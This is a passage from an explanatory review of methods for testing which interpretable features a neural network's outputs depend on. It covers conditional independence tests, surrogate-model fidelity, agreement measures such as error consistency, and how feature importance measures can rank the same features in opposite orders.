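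- The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares pairs of examples. After subtracting the class averages, it checks whether lesions with similar feature values also tend to have similar outputs. It can detect relations of almost any shape, including a feature that makes outputs more variable without raising or lowering them. Because the number of pairs grows quickly, the researchers ran it on 1,000 random lesions.

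They counted a feature as used if at least two of the three tests were significant.

To check the method itself, they included four features that should be nearly useless: the lesion's orientation in the photograph, its symmetry about a random axis, the image's number in the archive, and the digit that a handwriting classifier "recognised" in the lesion's outline. By majority vote, the paper reports, the outputs used these features in only 2 of 92 cases, both involving the archive number. (The detailed results contain a third case, for random symmetry.) The vote was much more often positive for the other features:

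| Feature | Melanoma scores (9) | Keratosis scores (6) | Eight-class scores (8) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Colour | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Patient's age | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| Patient's sex | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Coloured patches | 9 | 5 | 8 | 22 |

These are the majorities in the detailed results. For dermoscopic structures, the paper's text gives slightly higher numbers, which add up to 6.

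The results for asymmetry and border are reassuring, since the ABCD rule is meant to detect melanoma and both features passed for all nine melanoma scores. But the eight-class system also has a melanoma score, for which border and colour passed but asymmetry did not.

The bottom half of the table is more worrying. The coloured patches are objects lying next to the lesion in some photographs. In the archive, they appear only in pictures of harmless moles on children, so a network could learn to associate patches with harmless moles. A patch next to a melanoma might then lower the score.

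### Why the three tests disagree

For the eight features in the table, all three tests agreed in only about half of the 184 cases. They disagreed most on dermoscopic structures, where HSIC was significant for 20 of the 23 outputs, partial correlation for 4 and FCIT for none. The researchers concluded that lesions with many structures are probably harder to classify, which would make the outputs less clear-cut without favouring any class.

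The label alone could also produce dependence in the HSIC test, because subtracting class averages removes differences in level between the classes but not differences in spread. Suppose melanomas have 0 to 5 structures and outputs from 0.1 to 0.9, while harmless moles have 0 or 1 structures and outputs below 0.05. Even if structures and outputs are unrelated within each class, large deviations from the class average in one will tend to occur with large deviations in the other, because both occur among melanomas. HSIC can detect this as dependence.

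The results for the useless features suggest that something like this did happen. HSIC was significant in 12 of those 92 cases, while a threshold of 0.01 should produce about one by chance. A year later, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues used a conditional version of HSIC in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence* and shuffled the values only among examples with the same label, which avoids the problem.

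A majority vote among the three tests protects against one erratic test, but it also misses any kind of relation that only one of them can detect.

Better tests solve only part of the problem. Penzel and colleagues cite a proof by Shah and Peters that, for continuous quantities, no conditional dependence test can control false positives for every distribution and still be useful. This limitation largely disappears when the label has only a few classes, because shuffling the feature among examples of the same class gives a valid p-value for any distribution, provided that the examples are independent.

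The difficulty arises when the label is a number, such as a patient's score on an intelligence test, because hardly any two examples then have the same label. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) introduces a test for this situation in brain imaging. Like the method of Reimers and colleagues, it tests whether the predictions are still related to a variable such as age or head movement once the true value is taken into account. Partial correlation, even the rank-based version, can fail here if the outputs are slightly non-normal or the relations slightly curved.

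Spisak solves this by estimating how the suspect variable depends on the label, then generating shuffled copies of the variable that preserve this dependence but lose any additional link to the predictions. The p-value is the share of copies whose R² with the predictions is at least as high as the original's. On brain scans from 1,865 people, the test found previously unreported confounders, and in several cases it still found bias after researchers had tried to remove it.

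### Features that fail although the network uses them

Suppose a network flags a room as cold when the temperature is below 15 degrees, and the true label follows the same rule. The network outputs 1 for every cold room and 0 for every other room. Because the output never varies within a class, no feature can correlate with it there. Temperature therefore fails the test, even though it is the only feature the network uses.

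The 2019 paper by Reimers and colleagues includes the opposite case, an "oracle" that ignores its input and returns the true value, like the program that looks up translations in the Parliament's records. Neither of the two features they tested passed for the oracle, even though one was strongly related to its output. This was the right result, but the oracle and the room classifier can't be told apart by their outputs, since both always return the true label.

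Milder versions of this problem are common in accurate networks, whose probabilities often vary little within a class. Testing the logits instead leaves more variation to study.

Small samples can also hide a feature that the network uses. In the 2020 paper, Reimers and colleagues tested a bird classifier on 120 photographs of two sparrow species that differ in their yellow facial markings and white throats. Neither the area nor the colour of these markings passed the test, and the researchers concluded that they were irrelevant to the network. But with 120 examples, even an ordinary correlation has to reach about 0.18 to be significant at 0.05. The researchers also suggested that the object-recognition network might identify toasters and hairdryers from their surroundings, since the area of these objects did not pass. But each object appears in fewer than 75 photographs, so a correlation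 would have to reach about 0.37 to be significant at the study's threshold of 0.001.

The result for lesion symmetry reversed between the two studies. In the 2020 paper, symmetry passed the test for seborrheic keratosis (p = 0.022) but failed it for melanoma (p = 0.632). The 2021 study used the same network design but different images and the three-test vote, and symmetry passed for all nine melanoma scores and failed for all six keratosis scores. The later result seems more reliable because it holds across several architectures and all three tests agree on it.

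With large samples, by contrast, even a very weak association can be statistically significant, as in the per-feature regressions. Most of the skin-lesion tests used 10,015 images, where a partial correlation of 0.026 is enough to be significant at the 0.01 level. The 22 positive votes for coloured patches therefore don't show how much patches affect the outputs. Reporting the R² within classes alongside each p-value would help show this.

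### Features that pass although the network ignores them

A feature can pass because it correlates with another feature that the network uses. For example, consider the network that judges difficulty by rare words, and suppose that among texts with the same label, rare words have a correlation of 0.8 with its output and 0.5 with sentence length. If nothing else links sentence length to the output, their correlation is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. This would be significant at the 0.01 level with about 40 texts.

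The causal graph excludes this case by assumption, since it represents an image as the feature under test plus all the features independent of it. Real features overlap, as Reimers and colleagues acknowledge in the skin-lesion study. They point out that the length of a lesion's border contains information about its area, while their border measure does not. Their measure therefore avoids overlap with size, but not with other features that might accompany an irregular border.

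The archive number is the clearest example, because the networks never receive it. Penzel and colleagues got the same result in 2022. They think the number is a proxy for the image's source, because images from the same source have consecutive numbers. Sources might differ in their cameras or patients.

The networks don't receive the patient's age either, although they might infer it from signs such as body hair. The study measures skin colour from a 10 × 10 pixel square in the corner of the photograph, so the measure probably also reflects lighting. Even the patches, which are visible in the network's input, might partly be a proxy for other distinctive features of the photographs of children.

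Researchers can hold the rival feature constant along with the label, but only if they have thought of it and measured it. Among texts with the same label and the same share of rare words, sentence length would then no longer correlate with the output.

Holding the label constant can also create a relation that wasn't there before. In the graph, the label determines the features, which is a reasonable assumption if the label is a disease and the feature is a symptom. For reading difficulty, the features may instead determine the label. Suppose a teacher calls a text hard if it has long sentences, rare words or both, and the four possible combinations are equally common. Over all texts, sentence length and rare words are unrelated, so sentence length has no correlation with the output of a network that detects only rare words. Among the hard texts, however, those without long sentences must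 have rare words, so sentence length has a correlation of −0.5 with the output. It therefore passes the test because of how the teacher assigned the labels.

This is a good reason to look at the ordinary correlation as well. If a feature has no relation to the outputs overall but a strong one within a class, the network may have learned something subtle, or the label may depend on the feature.

The researchers have changed their position on how much a positive result proves. In the 2020 paper, Reimers and colleagues wrote that if feature and output are dependent given the label, "we know that X causes P", where X is the feature and P the prediction. Two years later, Penzel and colleagues wrote that the method can't establish that changing the feature would change the prediction. It can detect whether information contained in the feature reaches the prediction. The weaker claim seems right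 to me based on the archive number alone, which clearly passes the test without causing anything.

*Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner* (Dai, Shen and Pan, 2022) describes a test with a similar name that holds the other features constant instead of the label, and checks whether the feature under test helps to predict the label. A positive result means that the feature carries information about the task that the other features lack, but does not show whether a particular network uses that information.

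### Later uses of the test

Penzel and colleagues (2022) applied the test repeatedly during training. In an artificial task with 100 input features, only two of which carried information about the class, the classifier's outputs depended on 26 features at first and only the two informative ones by the end. This is good evidence for the method because the researchers knew which features were informative. The method worked less well on handwritten digits, where one of the three tests flagged nearly every feature throughout training.

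They then trained two networks of the same design to tell melanomas from harmless moles, using more than 33,000 images. One started from random weights and the other from weights already trained on everyday photographs. After training, both used about 60% of the twelve features from the 2021 study, including colour, which had rarely passed in that study. But the pre-trained network relied more on the border, while the randomly initialised one relied more on dermoscopic structures. A quarter of the features passed the test for the pre-trained network before it had been trained on any skin lesions. Passing the test therefore doesn't mean a network has learned to rely on a feature for its task.

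Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances* (2023), tested networks that predict from drone images whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. Of eight features, three passed for the basic network: head diameter, image brightness and photo date. The result for head diameter is encouraging because farmers use it to judge readiness. The date no longer passed for a version with corrected predictions.

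Brightness and date are hard to separate because the weather differed between recording days. Heads also grow over time, so diameter may correlate with date even among plants that are not yet ready. To get more than a yes-or-no result, Penzel and colleagues plotted the outputs against each feature separately for ready and unready plants. Among unready plants, larger heads and brighter images went with higher outputs. The plots also show relations that run in opposite directions in the two classes, which a single partial correlation can hide by averaging over both. The researchers caution that the plots don't show what would happen if someone changed a feature.

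Büchner, Penzel and colleagues (2024), in *Facing Asymmetry*, began by applying the test to 17 networks that recognise facial expressions, using photographs of 36 healthy people and 36 patients with paralysis on one side of the face. Two measures of facial symmetry passed the test in 33 of 34 cases. The researchers described this as evidence of association only, and then manipulated the symmetry of artificial faces. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, also moved to graded changes to images, partly because the conditional test gives only a yes-or-no answer.

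Others still use conditional tests, including two papers from 2026. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* applied Spisak's test, and a companion test of whether a confounder fully accounts for the predictions, to predictions of sleep health from brain data in the UK Biobank, a large health database. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* tests whether groups of units inside a network carry class information that the rest of their layer lacks. It starts with large groups and moves to smaller ones, while limiting the chance of any false positive across all the tests.

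## Predicting the network's outputs from all the features together

Testing features one at a time can't show whether the whole set is enough to reproduce a network's outputs. It can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a network scores how repetitive a text is, and its score equals the number of words minus the number of different words. The two counts have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, because longer texts have more of both. A linear regression on either count alone predicts the score with an R² of only 0.10, while a regression on both has an R² of 1.

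Even a joint linear regression fails when there is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose a network classifies a room as uncomfortable if the window is open in winter or closed in summer, and all four combinations of window and season are equally common. The network then classifies half of the rooms as uncomfortable in each season, and half for each window position. A linear regression on both features therefore has an R² of 0, although the two features together fully determine the output.

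Real features can also look useless alone. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes models that predict which of two AI responses people prefer. People's choices had a correlation of 0.017 with a response's sentiment and −0.007 with its politeness markers. The paper still reports that combining such weak features helped with subtle cases that were difficult for a model using only the text.

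### Training and testing a surrogate model

To test whether the features are sufficient, researchers train a surrogate model, an interpretable model that reproduces the network's outputs instead of the true labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes the appeal: people can reason directly with the surrogate instead of querying the network. The procedure has four steps:

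1. Run the network on inputs that it did not see in training, and record its output scores.
2. Compute the hand-crafted features of the same inputs.
3. Train the surrogate on one part of these examples, often 80%, to predict the network's scores from the features.
4. Predict the scores of the remaining examples and compare them with the network's actual scores.

The last step measures fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs on new examples. The usual measure is held-out R²:

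R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the network's score for test example i, ŷᵢ is the surrogate's prediction of it, and ȳ is the network's average score. Suppose the network gives four test texts scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the surrogate predicts 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The squared errors add up to 0.02, and the squared distances of the network's scores from their average add up to 0.20, so R² is 0.90. A surrogate that always predicts the average has an R² of 0, and a worse one has a negative R². If the surrogate predicted the four scores in reverse order, R² would be −3, although the squared correlation would be 1.

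Holding out examples matters much more here than with a single feature. A linear regression on 108 features unrelated to the outputs will reach an R² of about 0.11 on average if researchers fit and test it on the same 1,000 paragraphs. On new paragraphs, its R² would be below zero. Related examples, such as paragraphs from the same speech, should all go into the same part of the split.

R² depends on how much the network's scores vary, so it helps to report the typical error too. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model built surrogates of medical risk models only by querying them. Its surrogates differed from the audited models' logits by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's surrogates. Around a risk of 50%, a logit error of 0.126 is about 3 percentage points.

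Researchers can also choose the inputs themselves. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) prompted language models with many simulated patients, described by variables such as blood pressure and body mass index. Simulation lets researchers independently vary features that usually go together, but a surrogate trained on unusual patients may match the language model's outputs less closely for ordinary ones.

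### Missing features or the wrong kind of surrogate

A poor surrogate doesn't prove that the features are insufficient, since the surrogate may combine them in the wrong way. Researchers can find out by training several kinds on the same features and the same split:

- A linear surrogate gives each feature one weight.
- An additive surrogate gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. It can represent a network that flags both cold and hot rooms.
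- A tree-based surrogate, such as a random forest, can also represent interactions, including the one between window and season.

If an additive surrogate has much higher fidelity than a linear one, the network's scores vary nonlinearly with some features. A further jump with trees suggests that features interact. If even the trees do badly, the features probably lack information that the scores depend on, though the surrogate may also need more examples. More examples would help if fidelity is noticeably higher when the surrogate is trained on all of the data than on half of it.

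Another check is to look for pairs of inputs with the same feature values but very different scores. An ordinary classifier always gives the same input the same score, so these differences aren't noise, and no surrogate could reproduce them from those features.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, proposed a "linearity score", the R² between a network's predictions and those of a linear surrogate. Eshbaugh tested it on four networks that predict quantities rather than classes. One learned an artificial function, x × sin(x) plus noise, and the other three learned medical costs, concrete strength and California house prices. The first three columns below give each model's R² with the true values.

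| Task | Network | Linear model trained on true values | Linear surrogate | Linearity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x × sin(x) | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical costs | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Concrete strength | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| House prices | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The first row shows that a surrogate can score low even when the features are sufficient. The network's only input is x, so x is sufficient. The linear surrogate fails because the function has the same value at −x and x, which makes the best straight line flat. An additive surrogate could fit the curve.

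Eshbaugh emphasises that faithful surrogates predict the true values less well than the networks do. This mostly follows from arithmetic. If the network's errors are unrelated to the features, the surrogate's R² with the true values equals the linearity score times the network's own R². This product is 0.80 for medical costs, 0.57 for concrete and 0.55 for house prices, all within 0.02 of the actual figures. The surrogate also can't predict the true values better than the linear model trained on them, at least on the training data, because that model by definition has the smallest squared error of any linear model.

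In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained additive surrogates to reproduce the outputs of networks with two hidden layers of 512 units each. They built each feature's curve from either many small trees or splines, which are smooth curves joined end to end, and the two versions gave similar results.

Tan and colleagues checked the surrogate's curves by giving the network known patterns to learn. In data on bicycle rentals, they added 1 to the true value whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, then retrained the network. The surrogate's humidity curve gained a matching bump. In another experiment, they trained a network on medical measurements sorted into ranges, such as normal and high, and gave the surrogate only the original measurements. Its curves still showed steps at the boundaries between ranges.

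The additive surrogates predicted pneumonia outcomes and credit risk about as accurately as the networks. They were much worse at predicting bicycle rentals, with a typical error of 0.98 against the network's 0.38. Adding curves for pairs of features cut the error to 0.60. One important pair was the time of day and whether it was a working day, because rentals peak at commuting times on working days and around midday at weekends.

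Tan and colleagues found that an additive surrogate absorbs as much of an interaction as it can into the curves of the individual features, so a feature's curve can change shape because of another feature that doesn't appear in its plot. But when they added the interaction x₁ × x₂ to an artificial task, the curve for x₂ stayed the same. The average of x₁ was zero, so the interaction raised the output as often as it lowered it.

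In both of these studies, the networks' inputs were the features, so the only open question was what form the surrogate should take. Networks that take text or images as input can also use information that no hand-crafted feature captures. For the tumour and mug-shot networks described earlier, known features accounted for only 18% and 22.3% of the variance. Tree-based surrogates could show how much of the remaining variance comes from interactions among those features.

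### Surrogates of essay scorers and reward models

A fairly ordinary set of features can predict neural networks' scores for school essays very well. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) trained transformers to score pupils' answers to three writing prompts, with about 12,700 answers per prompt. For each prompt, one network scored expression and another scored conventions, such as grammar and punctuation. Hemenway and Wolfe then tried to reproduce the six networks' scores from 61 features, including word length, sentence structure and the overlap in vocabulary between neighbouring sentences.

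A random forest reached a held-out R² of 0.81 to 0.95. Linear regressions did much worse when the researchers first averaged the features within six predefined groups (0.33 to 0.57) or within clusters of correlated features (0.26 to 0.55). Factor analysis, which compresses the features into a few underlying dimensions, gave 0.43 to 0.86.

Hemenway and Wolfe caution that they tested the linear regressions on the same answers used to fit them. This can't have mattered much, since with ten group scores and 12,700 answers, chance would inflate R² by less than 0.001. The bigger problem is that the forest had all 61 features while the linear models had at most ten summaries of them. The researchers say they can't tell whether the forest predicted better because of curves, interactions or the information lost in averaging. A linear regression on all 61 features would separate the effect of averaging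 from the other two.

Reward models' outputs seem harder to reproduce from features. A reward model is a network that scores a chatbot's responses by how much people would like them, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used two datasets of people's choices between responses. They described each response by 84 features, such as length, politeness, emotion and flattery, and added background data about the users and conversations. They used the differences between the two responses in a pair to predict the probability that a reward model would rank the pair correctly.

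For pairs that the reward model had not seen in training, the R² for predicting success at ranking, rather than the reward scores themselves, was 0.52 on one dataset and 0.38 on the other. Neither figure comes from the 84 features alone. On the first dataset, the strongest predictor was which of 21 chatbots had written each response, which the reward model could only infer from the text. Verhoeven and colleagues made the predictions with a small neural network, which is itself hard to interpret but can still test whether the features are sufficient.

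Language models can also supply the features. *LAMP* (2025) asked language models to name the factors behind a classification and give each one a weight, then fitted a linear surrogate that applies only near that example. For modified versions of the text, the surrogates predicted the models' probabilities better than always guessing the average or 0.5. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes a way to split a language-model judge's verdict into scores for named qualities, such as a paper's rigour and novelty, that add up to the total. The qualities come from the judge's justifications, which may differ from what produced the verdict.

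### Dividing the variance between groups of features

Features often come in groups, and a surrogate can show how much each group adds. Suppose the vocabulary features of a text give a held-out R² of 0.30 on their own, the sentence-structure features give 0.25, and both groups together give 0.40. The combined R² is less than the sum of 0.55 because the two groups carry some of the same information.

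| Part of the variance | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only vocabulary | 0.40 − 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Only sentence structure | 0.40 − 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Either group | 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Neither group | 1 − 0.40 | 0.60 |

The shared 0.15 belongs to neither group in particular. If researchers add vocabulary first, it gets credit for 0.30 and sentence structure for 0.10. If they add sentence structure first, it gets 0.25 and vocabulary gets 0.15. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* uses a fixed order. The researchers first used a harmfulness score to predict the rewards that language models received in training, then added simple text features such as response length. In one environment the harmfulness score alone predicted almost nothing, and in most environments the text features accounted for a sizeable part of the remaining variation.

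*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate AI responses, reports the R² values needed to divide the explained variance between two groups of features. Predicting ratings only from which model wrote a response and its position on the screen gave an R² of 0.195. Adding text measures of qualities that participants had been surveyed about raised this to 0.226. Adding features outside the survey instead, such as length, raised it to 0.231, and adding both groups raised it to 0.256. The surveyed qualities therefore uniquely contribute 0.025 and the other features 0.030, with only 0.006 shared, so the two groups carry largely different information about the ratings.

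The shared part can be negative. For the network that scores repetition, each word count has an R² of 0.10 alone and the two have 1.00 together, so the shared part is 0.10 + 0.10 − 1.00 = −0.80. It is negative because the two counts together explain more of the variation in the network's output than the sum of what each explains alone. The method also becomes unwieldy with many groups, since three groups produce seven parts and five produce 31.

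### Separating what the features explain from the remainder

Researchers can measure the unexplained part and also try to find out what is in it. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) developed a method that splits a prediction into a part due to labelled attributes and a remainder. They tested it on a network that recognises scenes in photographs. The attributes were 112 objects and parts of objects, such as sky, beds and shelves, which people had marked as present or absent in each image.

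The first step is a linear surrogate that predicts the network's chosen class from the attributes, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The second step keeps those weights fixed and adds a few combinations of the network's own learned features:

class score = weighted sum of attributes + weighted sum of a few learned combinations

The method must fit the attributes first, because if it fitted both parts at once, it could copy the network's final layer without using the attributes. This order credits the attributes with everything that either part could explain.

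Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted the surrogate to a different collection of photographs from the one used to train the network, so they also estimated an upper limit on how often it could match the network's choices. They did this by training a linear model on all of the network's learned features and measuring how often that model matched the network's choices on the new photographs.

| Task | Attributes alone | Ceiling |
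|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 95.7% | 97.7% |
| 16 kinds of scene | 46.2% | 78.0% |

Six attributes (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) were enough to tell indoor from outdoor scenes. For the 16 kinds of scene, the surrogate used 29 attributes and still fell far short of matching the network. Adding eight learned combinations raised the match to over 75%. Some combinations had a recognisable meaning. When four were used, for example, the images with the highest values on one of them showed castle-like buildings, which could become a new attribute.

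The share of predictions recovered, 46.2% overall, also varied widely between scenes. The attributes recovered 99% of the network's "home or hotel" predictions but none for seven of the 16 kinds of scene. The researchers think this is partly because the new collection contains more homes and hotels than other scenes.

They then tried a concept bottleneck model, which is designed to be interpretable by first predicting named attributes and then classifying from those predictions. Using the true attributes of the birds in the test images, they could predict only 29.4% of the model's species outputs, compared with 26.6% for an ordinary network. The bottleneck model stores each attribute as a continuous value instead of a yes or no, and those values may carry extra information about the species.

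### Why raw agreement misleads

When researchers compare predicted classes instead of scores, they often report how frequently the surrogate agrees with the network. This rate can be high simply because the network predicts one class most of the time. If a network classifies 90% of moles as harmless, a surrogate that always predicts "harmless" agrees with it 90% of the time.

Accuracy inflates agreement as well. Suppose a network is right on 92.2% of two-class examples and a classical model on 73.2%, a gap of about the size found for translated texts. With two classes, the models agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens in

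0.922 × 0.732 + 0.078 × 0.268 = 0.696

or about 69.6% of cases. Two models with nothing in common except being fairly accurate would therefore agree on more than two thirds of the examples.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced error consistency to correct for this. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, to whether each model is right or wrong on each example:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

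If the two models agree on 75% of the examples, κ = (0.750 − 0.696)/(1 − 0.696) = 0.18. A κ of 0 means they share errors no more often than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they err on exactly the same examples.

These two models could not reach a κ of 1, because the classical model makes 19 percentage points more errors. They can agree on at most 81% of the examples, which caps κ at 0.38. Their κ of 0.18 is nearly half of that maximum. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that κ is always 0 if exactly one of the models is perfect. When two models are equally accurate, a κ of 0.5 is what would result if one model copied half of its answers from the other and answered the rest independently.

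Klein and colleagues also found that κ is imprecise in small samples. Even with 400 examples, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, and many published differences between image classifiers were not statistically significant.

R² has a similar weakness because of label confounding. If a network's scores correlate at 0.9 with the true label, a surrogate that knows only the label has an R² of 0.81. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for language models that answer yes-or-no questions about a passage, to learn when an open model can stand in for one whose internals are secret. The squared correlation between the logits of Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o was 0.66 overall, but when the questions were split by correct answer, it was 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other. Fidelity within each class is therefore worth reporting alongside the overall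 figure, for essay scorers and reward models too.

### A faithful surrogate can use different features

Even perfect fidelity would not show that the surrogate works the way the network does. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes this objection using COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores. The model depended on race even with age and criminal history included, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so the linear model may depend on race only because it misses how COMPAS uses age and criminal history.

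An additive surrogate with curves for age and criminal history could test that explanation. If the weight on race disappeared, the linear form would have caused it. But no surrogate can rule out that race is standing in for something else, because race correlates with other information the program might use.

Rudin also argues that nobody can rely on an explanation for an individual decision if it is wrong 10% of the time. For important decisions, Rudin would use an interpretable model from the start. The pneumonia and credit results partly support this, since the additive surrogates were about as accurate as the networks they imitated.

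Fidelity measures only how well the features predict the network's scores. A held-out R² of 0.95 means that, on inputs like those tested, the features can predict 95% of the variance in those scores, however the network computes them. This is useful to someone who wants to anticipate the network's behaviour. Rudin accepts this use but would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Hemenway and Wolfe make the same distinction, and their results show why it matters. The forest reproduced the scores for conventions well, yet the features it relied on most were mainly about cohesion and completeness, not grammar. The networks may respond to those qualities, or to grammatical errors that the simple grammar features failed to capture.

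Chlenski and colleagues tested how often models that agree on answers also agree on the reasons. They removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded how much each model's logit changed. Across all pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the logits but only 0.45 for the changes. Most of this gap came from the true label. Among questions with the same correct answer, the medians for the logits and the changes were 0.50 and 0.43 when the answer was "true", and 0.41 and 0.43 when it was "false". The high overall agreement on answers therefore made the models look more similar than they were, and the within-class figures were a better measure of how far they agreed on the reasons.

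A surrogate may also fail on unfamiliar inputs if it relies on a feature that is only correlated with the one the network uses. For example, if a network responds to rare words and its surrogate uses sentence length, the surrogate can do well on ordinary texts because the two features are correlated. On texts with long sentences and common words, its predictions would be too high. Measuring fidelity on such texts takes little effort and can reveal the mistake before anyone edits a text.

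## How importance measures rank features, and how they can reverse a ranking

The other half of the usual test compares which features matter most to the network and to a classical model. This requires an importance measure, a rule that scores how much each feature matters to a model. There are many such measures, and two of them can rank the same model's features in opposite orders.

### Five common measures

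The simplest measure applies to linear models, whose score is a weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. The importance of feature j is its absolute weight, |w_j|, which is how far the score moves when the feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. This weight depends on the feature's units, so researchers usually rescale the features first.

Single-feature R², the measure from the per-feature regressions, is the squared correlation between the feature and the model's output.

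Impurity reduction is an importance measure for decision trees. The impurity of a group of texts is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of hard texts. A group of 50 hard and 50 easy texts has an impurity of 0.5. Suppose a tree splits it by sentence length into one group with 40 hard and 10 easy texts and another with 10 hard and 40 easy. Each has an impurity of 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32, so the split reduces impurity by 0.18. A feature's importance is the total reduction from all the splits that use it, weighted by the share of examples that reach each split and averaged over the trees. It measures how much the feature helped separate the classes during training. Features with many distinct values tend to score too high because they offer more places to split.

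Permutation importance comes from shuffling a feature's values among the examples:

importance = average error after shuffling x_j − average error before

Permutation importance measures how much a model's performance depends on a feature's correct values. If shuffling sentence length across examples lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 75%, the importance of sentence length is 15 percentage points. Performance can be measured against the true labels or, for questions about the model alone, against its original outputs.

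SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, to divide a single prediction among the features. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep this example's values and the rest take values from other examples. With d features, the contribution of feature j is

φ_j = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j. The formula averages what feature j adds over every order in which the features could join. Suppose the average output is 0.5. It rises to 0.7 if we know only a text's sentence length, to 0.6 if we know only its word length, and to 0.9 if we know both. Sentence length adds 0.2 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second, so its contribution is 0.25. Word length gets 0.15, and together they account for the full 0.4.

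Researchers rank features by averaging the absolute value of each feature's contribution over many examples. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so the ranking depends on the size of the weight multiplied by how much the feature varies.

### Only one of them suits raw text and images

A network that takes in raw text has no weight for average sentence length and no tree that splits on it. Permutation importance and SHAP have to change one feature while keeping the rest, but giving a text the average sentence length of another text means rewriting it. Both measures can score the words or pixels that a network takes in, but that doesn't rank hand-crafted features.

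| Measure | Linear model on the features | Random forest on the features | Network on raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute weight | Yes | No | No |
| Single-feature R² | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impurity reduction | No | Yes | No |
| Permutation importance | Yes | Yes | Only by rewriting inputs |
| Mean absolute SHAP | Yes | Yes | Only by rewriting inputs |

Researchers can also train a surrogate model on the features and apply any suitable measure to it, but the ranking then describes the surrogate. This makes R² the natural choice for the network, whereas a linear classical model can be ranked by its weights, which are already available. However, R² and weights can rank features differently even for the same model.

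### Three copies of one feature

Suppose a model's output is a + 0.5b, where a and b are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The dataset contains a three times, perhaps because three programs count sentence length the same way. Any weights on the three copies that add up to 1 produce the same output. Linear SVM training penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is lowest when the copies have equal weights. Each copy therefore gets a weight of 0.33, and b gets 0.5.

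The variance of the output is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Each copy has an R² of 1/1.25 = 0.8, and b has an R² of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Feature b ranks first by weight but last by R².

| Measure | Each copy of a | b | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute weight | 0.33 | 0.50 | b |
| Single-feature R² | 0.80 | 0.20 | The copies |
| Permutation (mean squared change in output) | 0.22 | 0.50 | b |
| Mean absolute SHAP, for normally distributed features | 0.27 | 0.40 | b |
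| Rise in squared error after retraining without the feature | 0 | 0.25 | b |

All of these figures are correct. Changing b moves the output more than changing one copy of a, but we can predict the output better from a than from b. If we shuffle all three copies together, their permutation importance is 2, four times that of b. Grouping near-duplicates before ranking would therefore remove this particular disagreement.

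The last row of the table is zero for each copy because the other two make up for its loss. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) distinguish information that a feature carries by itself from information that it adds to the other features, and point out that no importance score can measure both at once. In their example, a random forest predicts daily bicycle rentals with an R² of 0.90. Permutation importance and retraining both rank temperature, season, humidity and days since the start of the data among the top six features, but in different orders.

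A more sophisticated measure doesn't necessarily help. According to *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), correlated features can distort the results of retraining, ordinary permutation, and permutation that respects the relations among features.

### A large weight and no correlation

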